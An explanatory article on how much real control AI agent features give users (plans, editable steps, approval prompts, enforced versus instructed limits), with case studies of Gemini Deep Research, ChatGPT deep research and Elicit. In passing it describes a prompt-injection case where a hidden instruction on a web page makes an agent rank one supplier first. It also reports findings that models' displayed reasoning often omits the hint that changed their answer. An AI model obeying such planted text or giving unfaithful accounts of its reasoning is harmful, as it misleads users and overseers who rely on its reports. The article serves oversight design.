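# AI products that show a plan, let users edit steps or ask for approval: how much control they give

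## Plans, editable steps and approval requests, and how to test whether they give control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent acts directly on files, accounts and websites that belong to the user or to other people. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as acting for a user "under limited direct supervision". Many products let the user supervise by reading a list of intended steps before the work starts, correcting a half-finished result or clicking "allow" in a dialog. These features look similar across products, but clicking on them can have very different effects.

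### The loop inside an agent

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop and carries out actions such as opening a folder or sending an email, which the model cannot do itself. The software sends the model the user's request, a list of available tools and instructions for calling each one. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and gives the details it needs (for instance "move file", with the file's name and new location). The software runs the call, adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and sends it all back for the model's next reply. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, when the software reaches a limit on steps or cost, or when the user stops it.

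Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of 400 downloaded files. The first tool call lists the files with their sizes and dates. Later calls create subfolders and move files into them one at a time, and the model may also propose deleting files it takes for duplicates. The model works out each step from the text it has at that moment instead of following steps written in advance, so an odd result at call 12 can change every later step.

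Every action passes through the software before it happens, so the software can hold it, refuse it or show it to the user. But what the user writes normally reaches the model as more text, which the model usually follows and sometimes does not. An instructed limit is a restriction that someone states to the model in words, such as "do not delete anything", and that the model could still break. An enforced limit is a restriction that software outside the model applies. For example, the tool list may contain no delete function, or the operating system may refuse the agent's credential when the agent tries to write outside the folder.

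### Where the user can step in

The user can first intervene before the loop starts on the real work, when the system shows a plan listing its proposed steps. The user can accept, change or reject the plan. Between steps, there may also be an intermediate result that the agent will use later to produce the final output, such as a table that assigns each of the 400 files to a category. Correcting one row should change everything that depends on it.

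Immediately before a single action, the user may see a permission prompt or a confirmation request, which can look identical on screen. Fixed rules in the software, such as "ask before any deletion", trigger a permission prompt. The model itself generates a confirmation request when it assesses the next action as consequential.

While the agent is running, the user can interrupt it or take over. Feng and colleagues distinguish an interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from a takeover, which lets the user work directly in the agent's environment or do one of its steps by hand. After the run, the user can only undo what the agent did, as far as the software has saved what it needs to restore the earlier state.

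Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes interventions from emergency stops. An intervention changes an automated process temporarily, then lets it resume. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car may halt it while a group of small children walks past, or briefly take the wheel to keep it off the ground around a tree. Herrmann also thinks that intervention should remain the exception. He argues that people who have to correct a system repeatedly would do better to replace or reconfigure it.

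### What control requires

A user has control over an outcome when their choice changes it and they are able to choose well. A stop button does not give control if it is not connected to anything, or if the user has four seconds to judge a command in a language they cannot read.

This definition shortens a longer one from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which sets out four conditions a person must meet to reliably reduce the risks of an AI system they supervise. They need causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it. They need self-control, the capacity to decide on that action and carry it through, which a bored or exhausted person may lack. They also need fitting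 intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Causal power is the first half of the short definition, and epistemic access and self-control make up most of the second half. The paper calls a control that only seems to influence the system a "pseudo-option" and gives the broken stop button as an example.

Users may lack fitting intentions even when they are overseeing work on their own files. Sterz and colleagues describe the role conflict of a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the hiring software. An agent's user faces a milder conflict, because they are supposed to catch the agent's mistakes but also want the job finished, and choosing "allow" is the quickest way to finish it.

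The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an older debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be "in the loop" and still control nothing that matters, either because the morally important part of the process happens elsewhere or because the person only presses a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have behaved differently had these been different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

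Tracking explains why a good result proves little about control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It performed well, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, an agent may tidy the folder exactly as the user hoped, but the user was not in control if the agent would have done the same after the user refused.

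One part of their account weakens the case for approval dialogs, because they hold that control does not require a person to be close to the action in space or time. They also hold that the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, so a product could be under meaningful human control in their sense while its user controls very little. Judging how much control users have requires a narrower condition, that the agent responds to the reasons of the person using it. It still follows from their account that a well-placed limit, set once, can give that person more control than many approval dialogs.

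Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this theory a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

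The duty in Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products under EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent or research assistant is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own, so for most such products Article 14 serves only as a standard for comparison.

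The AI Act's human oversight requirements have gaps as a yardstick. Sterz and colleagues point out that they mix very concrete items, such as a stop button, with very vague ones, such as an understanding of limitations, and omit the system's inputs. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This objection is fairly strong for approval dialogs, because a warning about over-reliance doesn't change how many dialogs a user gets or how long the user has for each.

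### Five working tests

The five questions below are working tests based on the theory above and on how the loop runs. No statute or standard prescribes them.

1. Does the display match what the system will do?
2. Does an edit change the result as the user intended?
3. Does software enforce the limit, or does the model merely have an instruction to respect it?
4. Can the user detect an error in the time available?
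5. Does the system wait for an answer, and does it ask before the irreversible step?

The folder of 400 files can serve for all of them.

A permission prompt can show the coming action exactly, because the software already holds the tool call and can print it word for word. A plan is less reliable, because the model writes it before examining most of the files, and in the basic loop nothing forces its later calls to follow the plan. Plans can also be ambiguous: "archive old files" could mean moving them to a subfolder, or compressing them and deleting the originals, and "old" could refer to the date of creation or the date of last use. A user who approves that line doesn't know which the model will do. Feng and colleagues add that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the reader. Testers can check a plan by comparing it with the log of the calls that followed.

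Suppose a user edits an agent's plan for organizing a folder, deleting "remove duplicates" and adding "leave anything with 'tax' in its name where it is". A tester can run the agent on two copies of the folder, one with the original plan and one with the edited plan, and compare the results. If they are the same, editing the plan gave the user no control, though one pair of runs is weak evidence because a model's output varies from run to run. The agent may also stop following the edit partway through, for example if the model writes a new list after 200 moves and includes the tax files again. Or it may apply the edit more broadly than the user intended, leaving taxi-receipts.pdf in place because "taxi" contains "tax". *AgentClick* (2026), which presents a review layer for agents that run in a terminal, attributes the main benefit of such a layer to local corrections to the plan or draft,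 more than to the pause before execution.

**Limits.** "Never delete anything" is an instructed limit if it exists only as text given to the model. Removing the delete function from the agent's tools makes the limit an enforced one, though perhaps only on one route. If the agent still has a command line, it can delete files from there. It can also move a file onto another of the same name, which on many systems replaces the older file without logging a deletion. Testers therefore have to check which software enforces the limit and which routes it covers. A sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, covers many routes at once. If the agent works there on a copy of the folder, the originals survive whatever it does. Feng and colleagues want interfaces to show that a sandbox exists and whether it is still intact, and they warn that a poor measure of its condition could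 deceive users.

The same distinction applies to approval requests. Software enforces a permission prompt when it holds the tool call until the user answers, while a confirmation request appears only if the model produces it.

Even when the display is accurate and every button works, a user may not detect a harmful step. An agent might present 340 file moves in a scrolling list, with one button to approve them all. One of the files is budget.xlsx, and a second spreadsheet draws its figures from that file's current location. The list gives the correct name and destination but doesn't show that the move will break the second spreadsheet. A user who spends a full minute on the list has less than a fifth of a second per line. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can undermine epistemic access, and that people who see a system's output first tend to notice the information that fits it.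 A user who writes down beforehand which files must not move can check the list against those notes.

A count of approvals does not measure control. If two of 100 requests are harmful, a user who refuses only those two and a user who refuses only two harmless ones both have an approval rate (the share of all requests a user allows) of 98 per cent. But their detection rates (the share of harmful or wrong items a reviewer stops) are 100 per cent and zero. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure detection, time, mental load and recovery, rather than only check that a product has an approval widget.

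The timing of an approval request affects how much control it gives. An interface may show a plan beside a countdown and start when the countdown ends, which treats a user who has stepped away as having approved the plan. A request can also come too late. An agent might put 30 supposed duplicates in the recycle bin, empty the bin to free space, and then ask whether the result looks right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes a question that comes after an irreversible act as notification. Answering the same question before the bin was emptied would have taken no more effort and given the user a real choice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which delay or remove the irreversible step. A user who stops the agent after 180 of 340 moves is left with a half-sorted folder, and can undo the moves only if the software recorded where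 each file came from.

An agent that asked before each of the 340 moves would pass the timing test and very probably fail the detection test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in long chains, and recommends placing human decisions at defined points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions and judging the rest by their reach, cost and novelty, and by the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. For the folder, the agent would perhaps need to ask two questions, one before any move that would overwrite a file and one before emptying the bin. The user can check and reverse the other moves with a log and a working undo.

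## Gemini Deep Research: a research plan the user can edit

Deep Research is a feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report with links to its sources. Google released it to paying subscribers on 11 December 2024. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, explains that the user enters a question and Gemini writes a multi-step research plan for the user to "revise or approve". Once the user approves, Gemini searches, reads, and starts new searches based on what it finds.

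The sequence has hardly changed since. Google's help page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a plan with two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research", and a report that usually takes five to ten minutes. Users can leave the chat while they wait and are notified when the report is ready. The range of material Gemini can search has changed more. According to Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, it can browse up to hundreds of websites and, if the user chooses, their Gmail, Drive and Chat.

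Deep Research gathers information and writes a report. It doesn't reorganise the user's files or send emails, so a bad plan mostly wastes a few minutes of the user's time. However, a misleading report can do harm if someone acts on it.

### Why the team proposed a plan

The Deep Research team had to deal with vague questions. Someone who types "tell me about batteries" may want recent innovations or one particular battery chemistry, and a wrong guess wastes the whole run. In Latent Space's *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025), a podcast interview, product manager Aarush Selvan and technical lead Mukund Sridhar compared this to giving the question to an intern, who would first ask what exactly you wanted.

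The Deep Research team chose to have Gemini propose a plan rather than simply ask users what they wanted. People new to a subject often don't know what there is to ask about, so "which aspect interests you?" is hard for them to answer. A proposed plan tells them a little about the subject and gives them something to object to. In its demonstration, the team asked how milk and meat regulations differ between the US and Europe, and mentioned permitted additives and labelling as topics a plan could raise. A user who had never thought about additives could then decide whether they mattered.

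Users can also see from the card with the plan that something slower than a chat is about to begin, even if they never read the steps. Selvan and Sridhar (2025) explained in a conference talk, *How Deep Research Works*, that many people ask Gemini for the weather or a joke, and that waiting five minutes would not improve those answers.

A plan shows which topics the model intends to cover, but a newcomer to the subject can't easily see which ones are missing. Suppose the person asking about milk and meat wants to export cheese to the US but hasn't said so. A plan covering additives, hygiene and labelling would look sensible to them even if it left out import permits. Asking what they needed the research for would have revealed that they wanted to export.

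### What approval does in the developer interface

Google also lets developers call Deep Research from their own programs over the internet. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* lists "collaborative planning", the review of a plan before the run, among the additions in the 2026 version. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, includes the code for this feature, which shows what an edit and an approval consist of.

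The worked example takes three calls. In the first, the developer sends the request "Do some research on Google TPUs" (TPUs are Google's AI chips) with `collaborative_planning` set to true, and the agent returns a plan instead of a report. In the second, the developer leaves the option on, gives the ID of the first exchange, and sends an ordinary message asking for more on competitors' hardware and less on history. The agent returns a revised plan. In the third, the developer switches the option off and sends "Plan looks good!", and the agent begins the research.

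Google tells developers that they can approve the plan by switching the option off or leaving it out, and it is off by default. The wording of their message apparently doesn't matter. A developer who sends another correction but forgets the option would therefore start the research, while "Plan looks good!" with the option still on should only produce another plan. Google does not describe how the option works internally, but it is separate from the conversation text, so the pause before the research starts looks like an enforced limit.

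The example code reads the plan as text from the last step of the agent's reply, the same place it later reads the finished report. The third call refers back to the earlier exchange and contains no list of approved steps. The agent also doesn't support structured output, which would put results in fixed fields that another program could check. In the documented interface, the plan is text in the conversation that guides the model, much as the original request does. Google documents no program that checks each new search against the plan and blocks those that don't fit. It could run such a check without documenting it, but on the published evidence the content of the plan is an instructed limit.

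The developer edits the plan by asking the model to write a new version, rather than by changing a line directly. The model could make the requested change but also reword or drop a step that the developer was happy with, so a careful reviewer has to reread the whole plan after each change. The team also edited a plan through conversation when they demonstrated the consumer app to Latent Space. They asked for an extra step, and Gemini returned the plan with a seventh step on milk and meat labelling.

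Some of the user's strongest controls are outside the plan. In the app's source menu, users can deselect Google Search and limit the research to other sources, such as their own Drive. The Decoder reports that developers can shut off web access altogether. Deselecting web search should remove the agent's search tool, whereas writing "use only my own files" into the plan relies on the model to comply at every step.

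Even after the user approves the plan, the agent decides how much searching and reading a question needs. Google estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3, while a task in the more thorough version, Deep Research Max, takes up to about 160 searches and costs $3 to $7. Tasks can run for at most 60 minutes.

### How far the plan governs the search

The team told Latent Space that the accepted plan is a "contract", but by their account the model still has a great deal of discretion in carrying it out. The model decides which steps it can work on in parallel. Its two main tools let it run searches and read further into a particular web page, and it uses what it finds to choose the next search. For example, if a search turns up additives that the European Commission has dealt with, the model may check how the FDA, the US food regulator, treats them.

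Nobody could have put that check into the plan beforehand, because the additives only turn up once the model starts reading. Selvan and Sridhar described a similar case, a query about athletic scholarships for shot put. After finding the qualifying standards for the top division of US college sport, the model had to look for those of the second and third divisions to give a complete answer. In another example, a search for the best roller coasters for children led to a top-ten list that didn't mention children, so the next step had to fill that gap.

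These additions are a large part of what makes the product useful. The team said that without them a report would be incomplete and read like high-level bullet points. The word "contract" fits in the sense of a builder's contract, which fixes the result and leaves most of the method to the builder. It fits less well on enforcement. When the interviewers asked how the model picks the websites it starts from, the team said this was "not something we enforce" and that the model mostly decides, though it typically explores all the aspects in the plan.

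That last observation is reassuring about whole topics going missing, but it comes from the developers, who gave no figure for it. It is weaker evidence about small edits, such as a request to leave out one country. The model also decides when it has finished the steps. The team described a good deal of extra training on top of the standard Gemini model, meant to make it plan and research consistently.

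The team described automatic measures that tracked the length of the plan and the number of search steps, so that they would notice if a new model version behaved differently. Human raters judged qualities such as completeness and whether sources supported the text. None of the measures they named compares a report with the edits a user made to its plan. In the demonstration, when the milk and meat report appeared, the team talked through its sections and its point that the EU takes a more precautionary approach, but did not check whether the report reflected step seven.

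A user can check an added topic fairly easily by looking for it in the report, but a deletion is harder to check. If someone removes "history of dairy regulation" and the report has no history section, the model may still have used a third of its searches on history and left out the results. The user could see this in the list of websites it visited.

An approved plan also doesn't show what the agent will find on the pages it opens. Google warns that a file may contain hidden text designed to manipulate the output (prompt injection) and that the agent may come across malicious web pages. It also advises developers to be careful about combining sensitive internal data with web browsing. If a user approves the step "compare three suppliers" and one supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to rank that supplier first, the comparison could be worthless even though the plan on the screen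 is still accurate.

How well coding agents keep to their plans is a more serious question, since their later steps change files.

### Most people press start

The best-known evidence about how people use the plan comes from the team that built it, who told Latent Space that nobody edited it in early rounds of testing. Users could already edit the plan by typing a message, but the team added a button to make the option more noticeable. Most people still pressed start. Someone in the conversation compared this to "I'm Feeling Lucky", the Google Search button that skips the list of results and opens the first one.

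This evidence is thin. The team gave no percentage or number of testers, and "most people" describes the product as it was in early 2025. Neither the later product page nor the help page gives a figure for editing. Still, the team's admission deserves some weight, because Google had every reason to present the plan as a feature people use and tells users "You're in control of the plan".

It is less clear what the low rate means. A person who presses start may have read the plan and agreed with it, skipped it, or read it without being able to judge it. Neither a count of clicks nor an approval rate can separate these cases. To do that, a tester would have to plant a bad step in the plan, or remove an essential one, and count how many people notice. Controlled experiments on plan editing come closer to doing this.

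Many users may not judge the plan closely. The team described the product as a way to go "from zero to 50 really fast" on a new subject, so it attracts people who know little about the subject when the plan appears. The team also considered a setting that would let users trade more verification against more searching, but worried that users would set everything to the maximum. One team member said that, as a user, he would rather enter his question and leave the rest to the system.

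Pressing start without reviewing the plan can also be sensible. Reading seven steps and working out what is missing takes effort, while a poor report means a few minutes of waiting, during which the user can do something else. Once the report arrives, the user knows more about the subject and can ask for changes or more research. Users who do this still direct the research, but later in the process. This argument is weaker for longer, more expensive runs, and it fails for an agent whose mistakes can't be undone.

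The team said the plan is useful as a "transparency mechanism" even when nobody edits it, because users know why they are getting that report. This is partly right. A reader who sees that the plan never mentioned import permits knows not to assume permits aren't a problem just because the report doesn't mention them. But this only helps people who read the plan, and reading it doesn't change the report. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the plan gives users some epistemic access, but they exercise causal power only by editing it, which most don't do.

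Even if few people edit the plan, those who do gain control over the research. An expert who knows that a regulation has changed, for example, can add that to the plan in ten seconds. But if most of Google's users start the research without reading or changing the plan, showing it to them can't do much to catch errors overall.

### ChatGPT's deep research

According to Latent Space, Gemini and OpenAI's competing product both locked the conversation during a run in early 2025, so users could not chat with the model or change the plan. The interviewers preferred Devin, a coding agent that accepts changes to its plan while it works. The Google team replied that users had little opportunity to step in during a run of a few minutes, but that the team would want them to engage much more if tasks took an hour.

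OpenAI has since given users more control over its version. In November 2025, TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* reported that users could interrupt a long query to add context without losing progress, and that deep research was one of the intended uses. An update of 10 February 2026, reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), let users create and edit a research plan before the run and adjust its direction midway. Until then, users had commonly complained that they couldn't change a request after it started, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*.

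ChatGPT's deep research combines the two approaches that the Google team had weighed against each other. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before it proposes a plan that the user can edit. During the run, the user can follow progress, interrupt to change the focus, and change which sources ChatGPT may use. In September 2026, OpenAI extended deep research to ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for longer office and coding tasks, where users can also steer it as it runs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

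Being able to interrupt lets users fix problems they couldn't have foreseen when they approved the plan. Suppose someone researching heat pumps notices after four minutes that nearly all the sources are manufacturers' websites. They can tell ChatGPT to look for independent tests, or restrict the search to sites they trust. OpenAI offers two versions of that restriction. One confines web research to the listed sites, which would keep the manufacturers out, and the other gives those sites priority but still allows the rest of the web, including the manufacturers.

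Users have to be watching to interrupt a run, because it continues unless someone stops it, whereas research that needs an approved plan doesn't start until the user responds. OpenAI advises users to watch the live progress and the "running plan" and to interrupt when they want to clarify or narrow the research. That is sound advice for a five-minute run, but these products appeal largely because people can do something else in the meantime, which is why Google built notifications. OpenAI's help page has no figures on how often ChatGPT users interrupt or how reliably the research changes when they do.

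OpenAI states that ChatGPT's deep research uses only the read actions of connected apps, never their write actions. If the product's software enforces this, a user who approves a careless plan may get a bad report, but the run won't alter the files in their connected storage.

OpenAI also brought plans into ordinary answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, could show "an upfront plan of its thinking" in ChatGPT and let the user change course while it worked. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking* described this plan as a short explanation of how the model would approach a complicated request. Unlike the deep research plan, it was for the user to react to during the answer. It is unclear whether GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT's users in the autumn,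 kept this feature. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* reports that GPT-6 can begin answering in several partial replies while it is still reasoning, but doesn't mention an upfront plan. Partial replies may still help a user notice a misunderstanding early.

### Plans and reasoning summaries

Both companies also show users a summary of the model's reasoning during a run. It can look much like a plan on the screen, but it only describes steps the model is taking or has taken, and users can't edit it. The model uses the plan in later steps, so changing the plan can change the research.

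The developer interface separates the plan from the agent's reasoning. With `collaborative_planning`, the agent produces a plan and waits. A separate option, `thinking_summaries`, adds the agent's intermediate reasoning to the stream of updates and is off by default. The consumer app mixes the two somewhat, since its thinking panel shows both the model's findings and its planned next steps. Seeing a next step gives users control only if they can interrupt before it happens. In ChatGPT, for example, a user who reads that the model is about to look at US prices can interrupt and ask for European ones.

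Watching the work can also make people trust it more than they should. The Google team had expected users to leave if a run took more than ten minutes, but found that they valued the visible effort. The investor Jason Calacanis asked the team whether the product really had the answer after ten seconds and then just made him wait. Selvan and Sridhar recalled that some people tried to get it to visit as many websites as possible and reached the thousands. A high count is weak evidence of quality. One participant in the Latent Space interview pointed out that a user may be impressed by 70 websites when 30 of them are irrelevant.

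Displayed reasoning may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what led the model to its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the model's answer.

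Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages don't describe Gemini or ChatGPT today. The task also differed from deep research, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. To compare the rules of two regulators it knows nothing about, it has to run searches, which leave a record. The finding matters most for judgements that leave no record, such as why the model trusted one source over another. A summary adds another source of error because it may omit part of the reasoning.

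For those reasons, the list of visited pages is a better check than the text describing the model's thinking. Selvan and Sridhar said that Gemini tries to show all the sources it read, not only those it used in the report. If the thinking panel shows a comparison of European and American additive rules but the list has no FDA page, the model may have filled in the American side from memory. The team acknowledged this risk to Latent Space and said that, as users, they would be wary of a figure from the model's memory, even a correct one, until they could trace it to a source.

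## Elicit: a literature review whose intermediate results can be corrected

Elicit is an AI research assistant that works mainly with scientific papers. Ought, a US non-profit research lab, first developed it, and it has since become a company backed by venture capital. Its workflow for systematic reviews goes further than an editable plan, because users can correct the work itself at several points before the final report. A systematic review tries to find and summarise every study on one question, and governments use such reviews to design policy. According to Elicit's *Introducing Elicit Systematic Review* (2025), teams of three to five people take from three months to more than a year to narrow up to 20,000 papers down to between 30 and 100.

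### From question to report

According to Elicit's help page, *Systematic Reviews in Elicit*, the user begins on a setup page by entering a research question of at most two or three sentences, and can add rules about which studies count. Elicit uses the question to suggest searches, screening criteria and the data to extract. The setup page also lists the later stages, which are fixed parts of the software, so a user who switches off full-text screening can expect Elicit to skip it. The user can change the question later, but Elicit doesn't document which finished results it then recalculates. Screening and extraction have their own "Run" buttons, so it is safest to assume that old results stay unchanged until the user reruns that step.

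Elicit then searches for papers. A semantic search looks for papers whose meaning is close to the question, while a keyword search uses exact terms joined by AND, OR and NOT. The first search returns up to 1,000 papers. The user sees them as a list and can add or remove searches or upload their own papers, up to a limit of 5,000 to 40,000 papers depending on the subscription.

Elicit then proposes screening criteria, such as "participants are adults", which the user can edit, switch off or add to. An earlier guide, Elicit's *Conduct Systematic Reviews Steps 2-3*, describes a pilot on 100 randomly chosen papers, so that users can test their criteria before applying them to all the papers. When the user clicks "Run screening", a model checks each title and abstract against each criterion and shows the passage it relied on. A paper that fails any criterion is excluded. If it is unclear whether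 a paper meets a criterion, the paper stays in, at least under the rule for strict criteria in Elicit's *Introducing Strict Screening and 80-Paper Reports* (2025). The user can reverse the decision on a single paper, or move a slider to let more or fewer papers through. A second round of screening on the full text is optional.

For the papers that remain, Elicit fills in a table with one row per paper and one column per item, such as the number of participants or the main result. Editing a column's definition and rerunning the extraction changes that item for every paper. Clicking on a cell shows the supporting quotations. The help page explains how to check a cell this way but not how to correct one. Users can export the table and fix a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but that would not change the report that Elicit writes.

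The report is the last step. By default it draws on the 80 papers with the highest screening scores, and the most expensive subscription plans raise that to 200. After making a change, the user can regenerate the report.

### One corrected criterion

Suppose a researcher asks whether height-adjustable desks reduce back pain in office workers. Elicit gathers 600 papers and suggests the criterion "participants were office workers with back pain at the start of the study". After screening and extraction, 18 papers remain, and 12 of them found less pain among people who had the desks. The report concludes that most studies found a benefit.

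The researcher finds 300 excluded papers that failed this criterion. They realise they also want to know whether the desks prevent back pain, so they change the wording to "office workers, with or without back pain at the start" and run the screening again. Of the 300, 90 now meet the criterion, but 78 of those fail another one, for instance because the study had no comparison group. The first screening didn't make this obvious because Elicit labels an excluded paper with the first strict criterion it failed, as Elicit explains in *Screening quotes and exclusion reasons*. The other 12 bring the review to 30 papers.

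The researcher runs the extraction for the new papers, and only 3 of the 12 found less pain. That makes 15 of 30, so a new report should conclude that the evidence is evenly split. (A real review would weigh studies by size and quality instead of counting them, but the change would affect the later steps in the same way.) If the researcher had kept the old criterion and added just one of the 12 by hand, the count would have been 12 or 13 out of 19, and the conclusion would not have changed.

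### How tightly each edit binds

When a user edits a research plan, the model receives the new plan as text and determines how to follow it. Elicit's extraction step instead takes the list of included papers as its input, so the model can't extract results from a paper the user has removed. Elicit hasn't published its code, but by its own description, a user's decision about a single paper works like an enforced limit.

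A criterion gives the user less control, because a model still has to apply it to each paper. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, used Elicit to repeat a review of programmes that encourage physical activity. They added a criterion that papers must date from 2015 or later, but nine of the 30 papers Elicit included were older. It also excluded three eligible papers because it couldn't confirm their publication dates. Lau and Golder question the value of being able to change criteria if the tool doesn't always apply them.

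Their example is unlucky for Elicit, since a date filter only compares two numbers and needs no model. Most criteria do need a model, because no database field records whether a programme is something "local authorities could fund". Strict criteria, which Elicit added nine months after this test, automatically exclude any paper that fails them, but the model still judges whether a paper fails. Users who care about a criterion therefore have to check the model's decisions on it.

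Even a paper that the user includes by hand may be left out of the report. If more than 80 papers pass the screening, Elicit picks those with the highest scores, and a paper included by hand probably had a low one. Elicit doesn't document whether a manual decision raises the score, so a user with 120 included papers has reason to check that the report cites the ones they added.

### Judging a system by its steps

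Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the idea behind this design in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay explaining Ought's approach. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, which divide a task into steps that people can understand and supervise directly, to outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole and judge by their final results. They say the essay contains almost no new ideas and credit any it does contain mainly to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

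Their short-term argument is that people often have no outcome to check, as with long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. The same is true of literature reviews. If a report concludes that adjustable desks reduce back pain, the reader can't look up the true answer. They can only check whether the review found the right papers, excluded the right ones and copied the figures correctly. Their long-term argument concerns systems that learn to score well on a measure without doing what people wanted. A tool trained on readers' ratings could learn to write convincing reports, and the ratings wouldn't show whether the reports were right.

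One objection is that steps people can check may not be the steps that work best. In Elicit's basic workflow, the search comes before the reading, whereas Gemini's Deep Research can start a new search based on what it has just read. Expert reviewers work that way too, and the team behind the physical activity review also followed up citations. An Elicit user can add a search after reading the results, but has to think of doing so. Elicit seems to have recognized this limitation, because it has offered a more flexible Research Agent since December 2025. According to the release list on Elicit's blog, it added Routines in September 2026, in which the agent looks for new evidence and updates the user's work on a schedule.

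A commenter on Ought's essay raised a different problem, that people have limited time for supervision and may do better to spend it specifying the outcome than improving a complicated process. This objection is weaker where nobody can measure the outcome. But Elicit's developers do measure outcomes when they test the steps in advance, for example by comparing screening decisions with those in published reviews. Elicit therefore combines the two approaches, since users can also check the steps in their own reviews.

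The strongest objection to this design is that every step can look right while the final result is wrong. One of the reviews that Lau and Golder used, on fertility treatment, included 48 publications from only 45 studies, because some trials had produced more than one paper. Elicit could fill in all 48 rows correctly, and a reader who counted rows would still count some trials twice. To notice this, the reader would have to compare rows, and the supporting quotations don't help with that.

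### Papers that never reach the table

The most serious error of this kind is a relevant paper that the search didn't find. The user can open the row with a wrong decision and correct it, but a missing paper has no row, so a report on 30 papers looks the same whether 30 relevant papers exist or 80.

Lau and Golder's test shows how much this can matter. In February and March 2025, they ran the questions from four reviews by human experts through Elicit, adjusting its criteria to match the originals. The reviews covered vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. Elicit's sensitivity, the share of eligible papers that it found and kept, averaged 39.5 per cent and ranged from 25.5 to 69.2 per cent. The original searches averaged 94.5 per cent.

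Their figures for the four reviews add up to 195 papers that the experts included. Elicit included 70 of these and found another 34 but screened them out. The remaining 91 never appeared among the 500 candidates that Elicit gathered for each question. A user who corrected every wrong exclusion would have raised the total from 70 to 104, only 53 per cent of the experts' papers.

Most of the missing papers, 76 of 91, were in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searched, so Elicit had apparently ranked them too low. But it found 11 eligible papers that the experts had missed, which is why Lau and Golder recommend it as an addition to a conventional search.

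Elicit has changed a good deal since then, and it did much better in a newer test. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, used the titles of 888 reviews from Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical reviews, as search queries. On average, the search found 95 per cent of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. This is best compared with the 53 per cent above, because neither figure includes screening mistakes. Differences in the test may explain part of this very large gap. Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a working DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, and four of the eight authors work at Elicit, while the other four work at Pfizer. An outside team would need to repeat the test on the current version to settle how much the search has improved.

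The 95 per cent figure is also an average. Most of the 888 reviews had no missing studies, so all the losses were in the rest, and a user can't tell from the screen which group their own review belongs to. To check, they need information from outside the table. They can list ten papers that any good review of the subject must include and see whether Elicit found them. If three are missing, more are probably missing too, and the remedy is another search.

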